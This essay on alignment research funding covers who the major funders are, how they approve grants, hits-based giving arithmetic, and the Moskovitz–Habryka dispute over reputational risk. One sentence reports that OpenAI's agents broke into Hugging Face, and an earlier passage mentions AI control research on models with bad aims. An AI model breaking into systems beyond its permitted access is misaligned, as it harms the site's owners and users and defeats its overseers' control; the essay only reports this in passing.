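# Reputational risk and unconventional research in alignment funding

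## Who funds alignment research and what can embarrass them

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue the aims that their designers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says on the page for its grant programme, *The Alignment Project*, that powerful systems should act as people intend, "without unintended or harmful behaviours". Some of the work is engineering. Staff at Redwood Research, an independent laboratory, study how to get useful work out of an AI model safely even if the model's aims are bad, an approach they call AI control. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy and may not apply to any real system for years.

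AI companies do much of this research themselves. Outside the companies, it produces little that anyone can sell, so researchers depend mostly on grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that maybe 30 to 60 people in the world choose grants in AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs. These grantmakers have to judge whether a project is likely to work and, more or less openly, how it would look in a newspaper, because a bad headline can cause a funder and others in the field to lose money, allies and trust. Funders disagree about how much appearances should count.

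### From application to public record

Either the funder or the applicant can start a grant. Staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, describe three origins in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026): a proposal, often in answer to a public call; the renewal of an earlier grant; and a new organisation that the staff think up and then find a founder for. They have moved towards creating organisations, and closed a public call to free up time for it. The Transformative AI Fund, a small newcomer, takes applications from anyone at any time. Its managers expect a good share of their best grants to go to projects they would not have known to ask for (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). An odd idea is probably more likely to reach a funder through open applications than through headhunting.

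*Grantmaking* describes how Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, then investigates a potential grant. Investigators ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the key people are, why it might fail and what its downsides are. Longview recommends the grant only if at least two staff members think the opportunity is exceptional. Donors then receive a written case that includes the best argument against the grant and numerical predictions of its results.

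Funders differ in how many people must approve a grant. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grant investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving's staff approved $10 million for an institute he founded to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

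The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, works differently. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each of a dozen evaluators enters a curve for every applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn enters curves for how far he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software simulates many ways of delegating his money, and he can adjust the result. Applicants don't need support from a majority of evaluators. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, got a recommendation of $1.6 million. The six evaluators on the main panel accounted for $46,000 of that, and three on a panel concerned with freedom and concentrated power accounted for the rest.

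Funders differ in how much they publish about their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes most recipients, amounts and purposes, though three of its twelve evaluators in 2025 chose to stay anonymous. The Transformative AI Fund will list its grants in a database, but those that it and the grantee think should stay private will be counted only in totals. Longview's Frontier AI Fund is private, and Longview offers the fund's spending report to people considering giving more than $100,000. A published list lets donors check where their money went, but it also lets hostile readers search for grants that could embarrass the funder.

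### The payers at the end of 2026

The sizes in the table are approximate. The figures for Coefficient Giving, SFF and the British programme come from the funders themselves. Those for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for funders and grant seekers. Most of the totals cover AI safety broadly, so spending on alignment itself is smaller.

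| Payer | 2025 | 2026 | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B expected | Good Ventures, and increasingly other donors |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | The donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | Its board |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M, all causes | $20M–$40M planned, all causes | Jaan Tallinn |
| UK Alignment Project | launched | £27M awarded | Ministers, Parliament and co-funders |
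| Long-Term Future Fund | small grants | closing, about $3.7M left | Its donors and its host charity |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | pledges | $112B pledged by founders, for all causes | Themselves |

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. By the bulletin's figures, it accounts for more than half of what the listed funders expect to give this year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts how Coefficient, then named Open Philanthropy, began as a vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation the couple launched in 2011 to give away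 Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. It changed its name in November 2025, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures while it sought other donors.

Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* says that Longview offers tailored advice to people who give over $1 million a year. Longview therefore depends on several donors, any of whom can leave, while SFF has one. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (Garcia, 2025) counts about $29 million of SFF's 2025 total as going to AI.

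The Long-Term Future Fund matters more than its size suggests because many organisations got their first funding from it. Since 2017 it has made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Its managers announced in 2026 that they would close it. The Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million, takes over much of its role. Both are part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that serves the movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. The new fund does not automatically inherit the old one's good reputation. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats the successor as a new fund, to which the old fund's evaluation does not apply.

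The British government has the clearest alignment programme of any government. In February 2026 ministers announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. According to their press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the programme's £27 million. The coalition also includes Canadian and Australian bodies and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is modelled on the American ARPA. The government promised a second round in the release, but the UK AI Security Institute now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

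Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in 2023. It holds just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Company shares may provide far more. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that it plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. That stake would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, but how much of it will reach alignment research is unknown.

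The seven founders have also promised 80% of their own equity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, pointed out that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that the whole sum depends on the share price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the older donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could shrink most of the field's funding sources at once.

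### New, likely to fail, embarrassing

People call a project unconventional because it is new, likely to fail, or embarrassing, and it can be any one of these without being the others.

Novel research often combines ideas from fields that rarely interact. In 2025, SFF recommended about $1 million for a group called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, which brings ideas from the study of living things and societies to the study of AI. This combination is unusual, but it seems unlikely to cause a scandal in the press.

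High-variance research has a wide range of possible results, usually with a large chance of failure and a small chance of great success. A first grant of $25,000 for a pilot by an unproven founder is high-variance even if the idea is ordinary, and few outsiders notice when a pilot like this closes. The Transformative AI Fund's managers expect most of their grants to achieve little or nothing and a few successes to make up for them, an approach funders call hits-based giving.

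Publicly awkward research is work that outsiders may find ridiculous, offensive or alarming, whatever its quality. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, planned a 2026 round of $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement", including technology to raise human intelligence so that people can keep pace with AI. Critics could easily link this to eugenics, even if the science were excellent.

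Research that could embarrass a funder can also carry very little scientific risk. One example is a survey of whether the public believes chatbots can suffer. It belongs to digital minds research, the study of whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, for which Longview runs a dedicated fund. A competent team will finish the survey and learn something whatever the answers are, but headlines may still ridicule a wealthy donor for paying to ask about software's feelings.

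Spreading money over many grants is a reasonable way to handle a high chance of failure, but it doesn't protect a funder from embarrassment, since one embarrassing grant in a hundred is enough for a critical news story.

### An idea, a person, an association or a purchase

Research on human enhancement and digital minds can embarrass funders because the subject itself invites mockery, but conventional grants can do as much damage. A grantee may behave badly, or a donor may be disgraced, as Sam Bankman-Fried was when a jury convicted the cryptocurrency founder of fraud in 2023. A purchase can also cause embarrassment. Open Philanthropy funded the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for use as a conference venue, although conferences are a conventional thing for a charity to pay for.

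Embarrassment from association with a grantee is harder to foresee. Open Philanthropy once made a grant to OpenAI, and a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Personal ties between funders and grantees can also embarrass funders. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to distribute much of their remaining money through a new platform that one of them had founded, a reader welcomed their fee waiver but noted that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues because the field is so small.

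A funder who rejects every strange idea can still face scandals over people, associations and purchases. A count of past scandals is therefore weak evidence about the reputational risk of unconventional research unless it separates out the scandals caused by ideas.

### What a funder can lose, and to whom

Reputational damage is the loss of trust, allies, political influence, later donations or staff time because of a link to a grant. Lost donations are the clearest example, and they matter most to a funder with many donors, so Coefficient Giving is more exposed than it was when it served Good Ventures alone. Political access matters to anyone who funds policy work, because officials can decline to meet. Recruitment matters because the field has so few grantmakers, and Coefficient's staff report that they routinely hire fewer people than planned.

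Lost staff time may matter more than it first appears. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. Its staff expect a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, so at that rate each week the grantmaker spends answering journalists or lawyers delays about $600,000 in grants. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex or "created reputational risks" for the host charity and the movement. Many of them took disproportionate time, and he found himself shaping what he would consider around the charity's needs, though he thought its caution was reasonable. He doesn't separate legal from reputational problems, so we can't tell from his account how much of the time went to reputational concerns.

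It does show a spillover, the part of the harm that falls on people or organisations other than the funder who made the grant. A fund's managers chose the projects, but the host charity and a whole movement could have shared the blame. The same can happen to a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money for a project with no charitable status of its own. SFF requires any individual researcher it supports to have one.

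Living donors, at least, also risk their peace of mind. Moskovitz and Tallinn can't be voted out and don't have to justify grants to customers, but criticism reaches them personally, and they can stop giving whenever the unpleasantness outweighs the satisfaction. Concern for peace of mind seems to have played some part in Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024.

A public agency spends other people's money, and its critics can use elections, hearings and budgets against it. It also faces questions that a private donor like Tallinn would not. When OpenAI and Microsoft put money into the British programme, Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) raised the issue of digital sovereignty, meaning whether a state should rely on American firms for such work.

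Companies that fund alignment research may face objections from shareholders who want the money back. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which can balance financial goals against social ones (Fortune, 2026), but Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, presented its giving as a cost to investors. Other critics suspect companies of buying approval, and that suspicion can extend to independent funders whose wealth comes from AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which is partly funded by Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, saw a problem with the next wave of such money, because the funds for scrutinising AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' valuations.

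## The case for backing research that may fail or look strange

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, published an essay on "hits-based giving", and Coefficient Giving still bases its policy on it. He judged grants by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough.

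The arithmetic doesn't favour risk in itself, and Karnofsky said he would take either kind of grant depending on the details. But he expected risky grants to often be the better choice. A few investments produce most of venture capital's returns, and he thought philanthropy worked in a similar way. Foundations don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can wait decades for a result and pay for many failures. He also thought a few past philanthropists had taken large risks and achieved enough to make up for a great many failed projects.

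Karnofsky expected the best grants to look wrong to many experts. If experts agree that an idea is promising and the evidence for it is strong, other funders have probably backed it already and more money adds little. A grant that eventually changes expert opinion could be a great success, but most experts will disagree with it at the start. He thought governments and other funders neglected the research behind the contraceptive pill because it was so controversial, which is partly why one private donor, Katharine McCormick, could matter so much. He therefore did not require strong evidence, defer to conventional wisdom or go to great lengths to avoid controversy. He would still have taken it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with him.

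The first of these arguments supports funding work that is likely to fail, and the second supports funding work that is unpopular. Neither shows that being embarrassing makes a project better. An embarrassing project may have few funders because funders are timid or because the project is bad.

### Safeguards, then and now

Karnofsky admitted that a funder who followed his advice would often look overconfident and badly informed, and would run a real risk of being both. To limit that risk, he wanted staff to consider the best and worst plausible results of a grant, and to be more cautious where the worst was very bad. He also wanted them to understand a field deeply or build a close relationship with someone who did. They had to disclose personal ties to decision-makers and look for the best arguments against a grant. He ruled out deception and coercion, however good the cause.

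These safeguards depend heavily on the funder being honest about what it knows. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and he refused to exclude friends' advice because he valued it most. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought compromise tends to produce defensible grants but few extraordinary ones. An outsider would struggle to tell a well-informed funder with unusual views from a closed circle of friends.

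He also worried that staff would avoid grants that were hard to defend in public. Open Philanthropy had them first write a case for internal readers, and other staff turned it into a public explanation only after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. This procedure lets an investigator recommend a strange project without also having to write a public defence of it.

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* sets out the current, more cautious version of the policy. The staff keep the example of the two $1 million grants but no longer mention work that is more than 90% likely to fail. They suspect that their estimates are more often too high than too low. Since failed bets can have real downsides, they may choose a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. They look for people with strong records and turn down projects if they can't tell what success would look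 like. This last condition could rule out some theoretical alignment research, because someone trying to work out what it means for a machine to have a goal may not be able to describe the answer in advance.

Coefficient still considers its willingness to fund "weird" ideas part of how it adds value. But it no longer lists the principle of not going to great lengths to avoid controversy. It has also replaced one of Karnofsky's historical examples, the movement that gave conservative ideas more standing in American law, with the much less divisive polio vaccine.

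### What a funder gives up by playing safe

Suppose a funder can make one of two grants of the same size. The safe grant yields 1.2 units of value for certain. The risky grant has a 5% chance of yielding 30 units and otherwise yields nothing, for an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units. A funder who always chooses the safe grant gives up an average of 0.3 units each time, a fifth of the risky grant's average yield. Over 100 grants, the average loss is 30 units, the same as the yield of one successful risky grant.

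The risky policy can still be miserable for the funder. A funder who makes 20 risky grants has about a 36% chance that none will succeed, while 20 safe grants would have produced 24 units. One success is worth more than that, but the funder may wait years for it and have only failures to show donors in the meantime.

The answer also depends on a guess about the chance of success. The two grants are equally good when that chance is 1.2 ÷ 30, or 4%. If a funder guesses 5% and the truth is 3%, it loses as much by taking the risk as it expected to gain.

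| True chance of success | Average yield of the risky grant | Compared with the safe grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.6 worse |
| 3% | 0.9 | 0.3 worse |
| 4% | 1.2 | Equal |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.3 better |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.8 better |

Nobody can tell a 3% chance of success from a 5% chance by reading a proposal, and a funder could make 100 independent grants and still not know which policy was right. If the true chance is 5%, 100 grants will produce three successes or fewer about 26% of the time. If it is 3%, they will produce five or more about 18% of the time. The size of a success is also a guess. If a success is worth 24 units instead of 30, the risky grant has no advantage even when the 5% is correct.

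Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had attached to grants and later scored as true or false. Events they had given a chance of 10% or less, 6% on average, happened 12% of the time. If the risky grant's chance of success were underestimated by the same factor, the true chance would be about 10% and the grant's average yield would double.

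That would be a hopeful reading, though, because many of the predictions were about things like whether a grantee would hire staff or open an office. About half of all the scored events happened, while great successes are much rarer. The people who made the predictions also usually scored them. Events that staff had thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them.

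We should also expect errors in the other direction, because a funder who picks the most exciting proposals from a large pile will tend to pick those whose promise it has overestimated. In the example, an estimate that is 25% too high is enough to erase the risky grant's advantage. This justifies ignoring small differences in expected value when the numbers behind them are guesses, but not avoiding all risky grants, since a proposal with an estimated value of 5 units would keep its advantage despite a much larger error.

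The calculations also treat money as the only thing a donor loses when a grant fails. Dustin Moskovitz disputes this because he considers a donor's attention and political influence scarcer than money.

### Following an argument to an unpopular conclusion

Oliver Habryka defends strange research on further grounds. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong. After Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding some areas, he argued with Moskovitz in public. He had a stake in the argument because he believed the new policy ruled out grants to Lightcone. According to the page for *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode about the dispute, Moskovitz has since deleted his account and his comments now appear as anonymous.

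Habryka thinks research on a subject as confusing as AI risk requires people to follow arguments wherever they lead. He says that doing this over a career practically always brings a researcher to some conclusions that others find shameful or absurd. If a funder rules out certain conclusions in advance, researchers have a reason to stop before reaching them, and the funder may never learn what they would have found.

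Habryka gives the example of digital minds research, whose findings could affect which methods of AI control are acceptable. He doesn't know what the research will find, but he thinks it bears directly on technical and strategic choices. He thinks funders should judge people by whether their thinking is consistent, whether their predictions come true and whether they have opened up new opportunities before.

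Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, described a similar change in his own habits. He used to distrust simple arguments that had surprising implications and made many people uncomfortable, but he came to think they deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in them. This is good advice about what to investigate, but whether to pay for years of work on the conclusion is a separate decision, because an argument can have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

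Habryka also doubts that caution protects a donor. He argues that critics who see a funder give way under reputational pressure have a reason to apply more. He thinks the public would tolerate a donor who made grants without explaining or defending each one, since it tolerates billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts. The comparison has a weakness, because many funders of AI safety ask officials to adopt policies, which yacht owners seldom do.

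### Did strange ideas bring in other donors?

Habryka said that the strange work brought in a very substantial part of the funding from other large donors. He named Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He thought they were attracted by places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and by work on decision theory, wild animal suffering, copying minds into computers and spreading civilisation to other galaxies. He expected talented researchers to drift away for the same reason if funders abandoned such questions.

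Moskovitz doubted that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. He thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He also suggested that Habryka could treat the dispute as evidence about how attractive the ideas were, since one of the field's largest donors was backing away from some of them.

Tallinn's account supports part of each position. In the *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018), he recalled that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had persuaded him through posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Tallinn then tested the arguments of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", as MIRI was then called, by looking for errors as he would in a computer program. So strange ideas attracted a major donor. But Tallinn was involved by about 2010, years before Karnofsky's change of mind helped bring Open Philanthropy into the field, so its grants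 can't have first drawn him in.

The evidence for the others is weaker. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists about $5.4 million from Buterin, $1.6 million from Tallinn and $770,000 from McCaleb, against $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't say why they backed such an unusual organisation. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate* offers another explanation for some of Buterin's giving. In 2021 he held a vast quantity of joke cryptocurrencies that their creators had sent him as a publicity stunt, and the post credits a few individuals with influencing where the proceeds went. A donor who likes strange ideas may also like conventional charity more. In that round Buterin gave 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency to MIRI and 13,292 to GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them.

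Habryka's list also includes only donors who were attracted. People who were put off by the same ideas would seldom say so publicly, so nobody knows whether the strange work attracted more money than it drove away.

### Famous successes and forgotten failures

The same problem, survivorship bias, affects the historical case for hits-based giving. Karnofsky cited the Rockefeller Foundation's spending on crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, along with the pill and the conservative legal movement. All three are famous because they had large effects. Bold giving looks excellent if 10 similar bets failed for each success, but it may not if 10,000 did, and a list of successes doesn't show how many failed.

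Karnofsky responded to this objection in a footnote. He wrote that he hadn't searched a huge field for his examples, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This weakens the objection by limiting the number of donors, but each may have backed many projects. In his later account he wrote that such successes seemed frequent enough to imitate "even accounting for survivorship bias", though he called this an impression and gave no count.

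Karnofsky has a better reply, which is that the successes can be very large. Some people credit the Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. In his example of a safe grant, preventing a death costs $2,000, so saving a billion lives that way would cost $2 trillion. A foundation that deserved all the credit could have funded an enormous number of failures and still done more good than by making safe grants. But the new crops also needed fertiliser, irrigation and millions of farmers willing to plant them. Nobody knows how much of the result to credit to the foundation, and that share matters as much to the calculation as the number of failures.

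Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) covers disappointments as well as successes. He chose fields partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk. Bioethics was a striking success. He estimated that $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s helped transform medical ethics, though he thought the funders had been lucky. Cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build machines from individual molecules, also grew slowly.

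Muehlhauser thought researchers in both fields might have harmed their own field by seeking public attention before doing much technical work and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. His sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to give a failure rate, but it suggests that the way researchers in a strange field treat neighbouring scientists can matter, as well as how strange the field is.

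A better test would count every grant in a portfolio, and an evaluation of one American government fund comes close. Development Innovation Ventures, part of the aid agency USAID, backed 41 innovations in its first two years. Duflo and Kremer (2023) found that most such innovations have modest effects or fail, but that the portfolio produced at least $17 of social benefit for each dollar. *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), NYU Abu Dhabi's announcement of a talk on the research, explains that the researchers counted benefits from only some of the innovations that spread widely. They compared those benefits with the cost of the whole portfolio, including the failures, so the estimate is a lower bound.

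This is good evidence that a few successes can make up for many failures. It is weak evidence for funding embarrassing research, because the fund supported things like cheap reading glasses and water-treatment dispensers. Innovations were also more likely to spread if they had been through rigorous trials, which is in some tension with Karnofsky's refusal to require strong evidence, although he was thinking of work that is hard to test. The fund's returns and support from both parties did not save it. It ran for nearly 15 years but, according to the Center for Global Development, ended when USAID was dismantled.

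### When alignment was the embarrassing cause

A careful funder would once have avoided alignment research. Karnofsky first came across the idea in 2007 and wondered why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. He guessed that they had good reasons and regarded the subject as a strange preoccupation of effective altruists. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' lack of concern was much weaker evidence than he had thought.

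Tallinn's interviewer recalled that around 2010 a respectable computer science professor could not admit to worrying about AI safety. Tallinn said that by 2018 people could discuss at least some version of the subject in public without being ostracised, though mass unemployment was still the strangest topic they could raise in respectable company. Government ministers now announce alignment grants in press releases.

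This history shows that embarrassment is a poor guide to whether a subject matters. A funder who avoided every embarrassing cause in 2010 would have missed this one when it had few other supporters. But it is a single case, and people cite it because the cause became respectable. The interviewer also asked Tallinn about cryonics, which had interested some of the same people and which he thought still faced "many weird social blocks". Someone who backed everything those people found interesting in 2010 would have backed cryonics too.

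Attention to appearances also helped alignment become respectable. Tallinn deliberately lent his reputation as a successful programmer to arguments that he believed but others dismissed. The philosopher Huw Price, who had heard the arguments many times, wrote that he began to take them seriously because someone with a practical reputation in software did. Tallinn also preferred to describe AI as an environmental risk, since people in every country need the same air and temperature.

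Respectability doesn't show that the early grants worked, either. Professors and ministers could come to treat alignment as a normal subject while the problem remained unsolved, and some of that respectability may have come from progress in AI rather than from philanthropic funding.

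## The case for guarding a limited reputation

Much of the case for caution comes from comments that Dustin Moskovitz posted on a forum for effective altruists in 2024, after Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas. Good Ventures wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. Moskovitz wrote that he generally thought the areas were valuable in expectation, so he had to explain why a donor would refuse to fund them.

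### What runs out before money

Moskovitz listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as "more finite than capital". Readers of *Bandwidth rules everything around me* (2025), a post about the dispute, later quoted his comment. He recalled a time when money felt almost infinite and he and his colleagues assumed that everything else was too. A $1 million grant barely changes what a donor that rich can give next year, but a month he spends defending it can't go to anything else, and he thought AI safety deserved more of his attention.

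Moskovitz said that nearly every area he funded took some of his energy, and that he found this energy harder to give where he lacked conviction. His political work made him anxious about retribution, but he accepted the stress because he believed in the work. Insect welfare cost him little money, but after thinking about it for a long time, he still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of funds than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over.

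Some of the pressure came from allies. Moskovitz explained less about specific decisions because he thought any extra information gave people more to attack. He later clarified that he meant effective altruists, who argued with him in public and in private messages about which areas he should fund. Withdrawing didn't end these arguments. Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, announced the withdrawal in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). The post drew 143 comments, and Moskovitz answered many of them.

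Some evidence from outside the field suggests that controversy reduces political influence. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarises research on companies that activists had boycotted. Politicians returned a significantly larger share of these companies' campaign contributions after the boycotts. A donor who funds political work could lose access to politicians in the same way, but a boycott is a much bigger event than a mocking article about a research grant.

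### Answering for what grantees do

Moskovitz also wrote that he could not "divorce" himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". He gave the example of a 2019 grant that he and Tuna made to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. People in the city still came to know Moskovitz as a supporter, and a public explanation helped only a little.

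He had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grants, so that he could tell critics he didn't control the choices. His team told him this was naive, and he came to agree that the public would hold him responsible even if an intermediary made the decisions.

Yet a donor has little control over grantees. In March 2025 the researcher Ozzie Gooen asked for more clarity about the relationship between Open Philanthropy and effective altruists (*Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*). Moskovitz replied that a funder can withhold money only after the fact, and that doing so greatly damages its reputation in the community. He said he couldn't have stopped Sam Bankman-Fried from appearing on podcasts, for example.

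Moskovitz had first tried to remove only the grants that caused trouble. He gave up because he couldn't predict well enough how a grant would turn out when it was made, and he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on that instead. So he cut whole areas where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was highest.

### A budget for strangeness

The idea that people will tolerate only so much strangeness predates this dispute. In *You have a set amount of weirdness points. Spend them wisely*, Peter Wildeford (2014) compared this tolerance to a currency. If one thing about a person seems odd, others expect the rest to be odd too, so someone who is conventional in most ways gets a better hearing for one unusual belief. On this view, a funder who wants officials to take AI risk seriously should not also ask them to take insects and conscious software seriously.

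Moskovitz thought something like this had happened to effective altruism. He saw the movement become less appealing to other funders as Good Ventures expanded, and he believed the two were related. He gave no figures, and the movement was also dealing with Bankman-Fried's disgrace for part of that time.

Habryka's opposite claim, that strange ideas attracted the other large donors, could also be true. An online forum or a small research institute can survive on a few people who love it, even if most people find it ridiculous. A campaign for a new law needs many legislators who are at least willing to be associated with it. The same grant might therefore help a funder recruit researchers and hurt its lobbying. A funder that does both has to decide which matters more, and Moskovitz was spending heavily on politics.

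### Why Moskovitz objected to "PR risk"

Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna cared about harm to their public reputation, or about work that was "weird" in a way that might create more problems for them. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right, and added that it created problems for the movement too. For example, he thought digital minds research could lead people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

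He then withdrew the passage because he felt that every reader had misunderstood it. He had read the second half of Habryka's guess as covering downsides other than harm to reputation, but readers thought he was confirming that the issue was publicity. He later wrote that he hadn't meant to argue against digital minds research, and that he included such minds among the beings who matter morally. He also asked people to quote his comments instead of paraphrasing them. It would be wrong to present the *Terminator* argument as his settled view, although other people may still find it persuasive.

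Moskovitz called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame", but he never denied that reputation was part of his reasoning. One reader of *Bandwidth rules everything around me* thought that describing him as more concerned about his reputation lost important nuance and made him look bad, while another thought the description was close to what he had said. The difference matters because a donor who only feared bad publicity could hire better press officers, but press officers couldn't give a donor more conviction about insect welfare or make him approve of what a grantee had done.

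### Three reasons to refuse a grant

Moskovitz's comments combine three reasons for restraint. A donor may want to protect himself from stress and criticism, or to protect the field from losing allies and influence. He may also refuse to pay for things he doesn't endorse. Moskovitz expressed this last reason when he wrote that he didn't want to wake up to find "somebody I personally loathe" on a platform he had paid for. When a commenter suggested that this was his main motive, he replied that it described some of what was going on but not everything.

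Two hypothetical cases help to separate these reasons, one in which nobody ever finds out about the grant and another in which a different donor makes it.

| Reason for refusing | If the grant stayed secret | If another donor paid | If the donor cares only about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting oneself | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears | Matters if it affects later giving |
| Protecting the field | Disappears | Remains | Matters in full |
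| Not paying for what one doesn't endorse | Remains | Disappears | Matters only as a sign that the grant may be bad |

A donor who cares only about results should count all the reputational harm an unconventional project does to the field, including harm to organisations he has never funded. He should also count any good it does for the field, such as bringing in talented people. If another donor will fund the project anyway, refusing it may do little to protect the field.

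The donor's own distress carries little direct weight in such a calculation because he is one person, but it could matter a great deal if it makes him give less. A 1% chance of driving away someone who gives $500 million a year would cost the causes he supports an expected $5 million a year. Similarly, the donor's attention matters to the extent that he would have used it to do something else of value.

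Refusing to pay for what one doesn't endorse is the hardest position to defend. If the donor agrees that a grant will do more good than the alternatives, his dislike of it isn't a reason to refuse. The dislike may still be evidence that the grant is overrated, since a donor who has often disliked how grants turned out may have noticed that his advisers were overestimating their value. In that case, he should lower his estimate and see whether the grant still looks better than the alternatives.

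Donors can care about more than results, and Moskovitz said he did. He preferred to leave potential value "on the table" and no longer wanted to be responsible for the community around some of the work, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value), so a better estimate of the benefits wouldn't answer his objection.

Other people could reasonably ask why a donor refused a particular project. If he simply doesn't endorse it, other funders learn little from his refusal about its quality or its danger to the field. But they should want to know what he fears if he is protecting the field, because their own grants could cause the same harm. Moskovitz hoped that others would fund the work he had left, which suggests that protecting the field was not his only reason, though he also thought more funders would spread the burden.

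### Adding a scandal to the example

The earlier comparison between a safe grant worth 1.2 units and a risky grant worth 1.5 on average left out reputation. Suppose the risky grant also has a 4% chance of causing a scandal that destroys 12 units of other value through lost donors, lost political access and wasted time. The expected loss of 0.04 × 12 = 0.48 units lowers the risky grant's expected value from 1.5 to 1.02, so the safe grant is better.

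The risky grant was ahead by 0.3 units and a scandal would destroy 12, so the two grants are equal when the chance of a scandal is 0.3 ÷ 12, or 2.5%. The funder could accept a chance of up to 5% if a scandal would destroy only 6 units, but no more than 1% if it would destroy 30, as much as a success creates.

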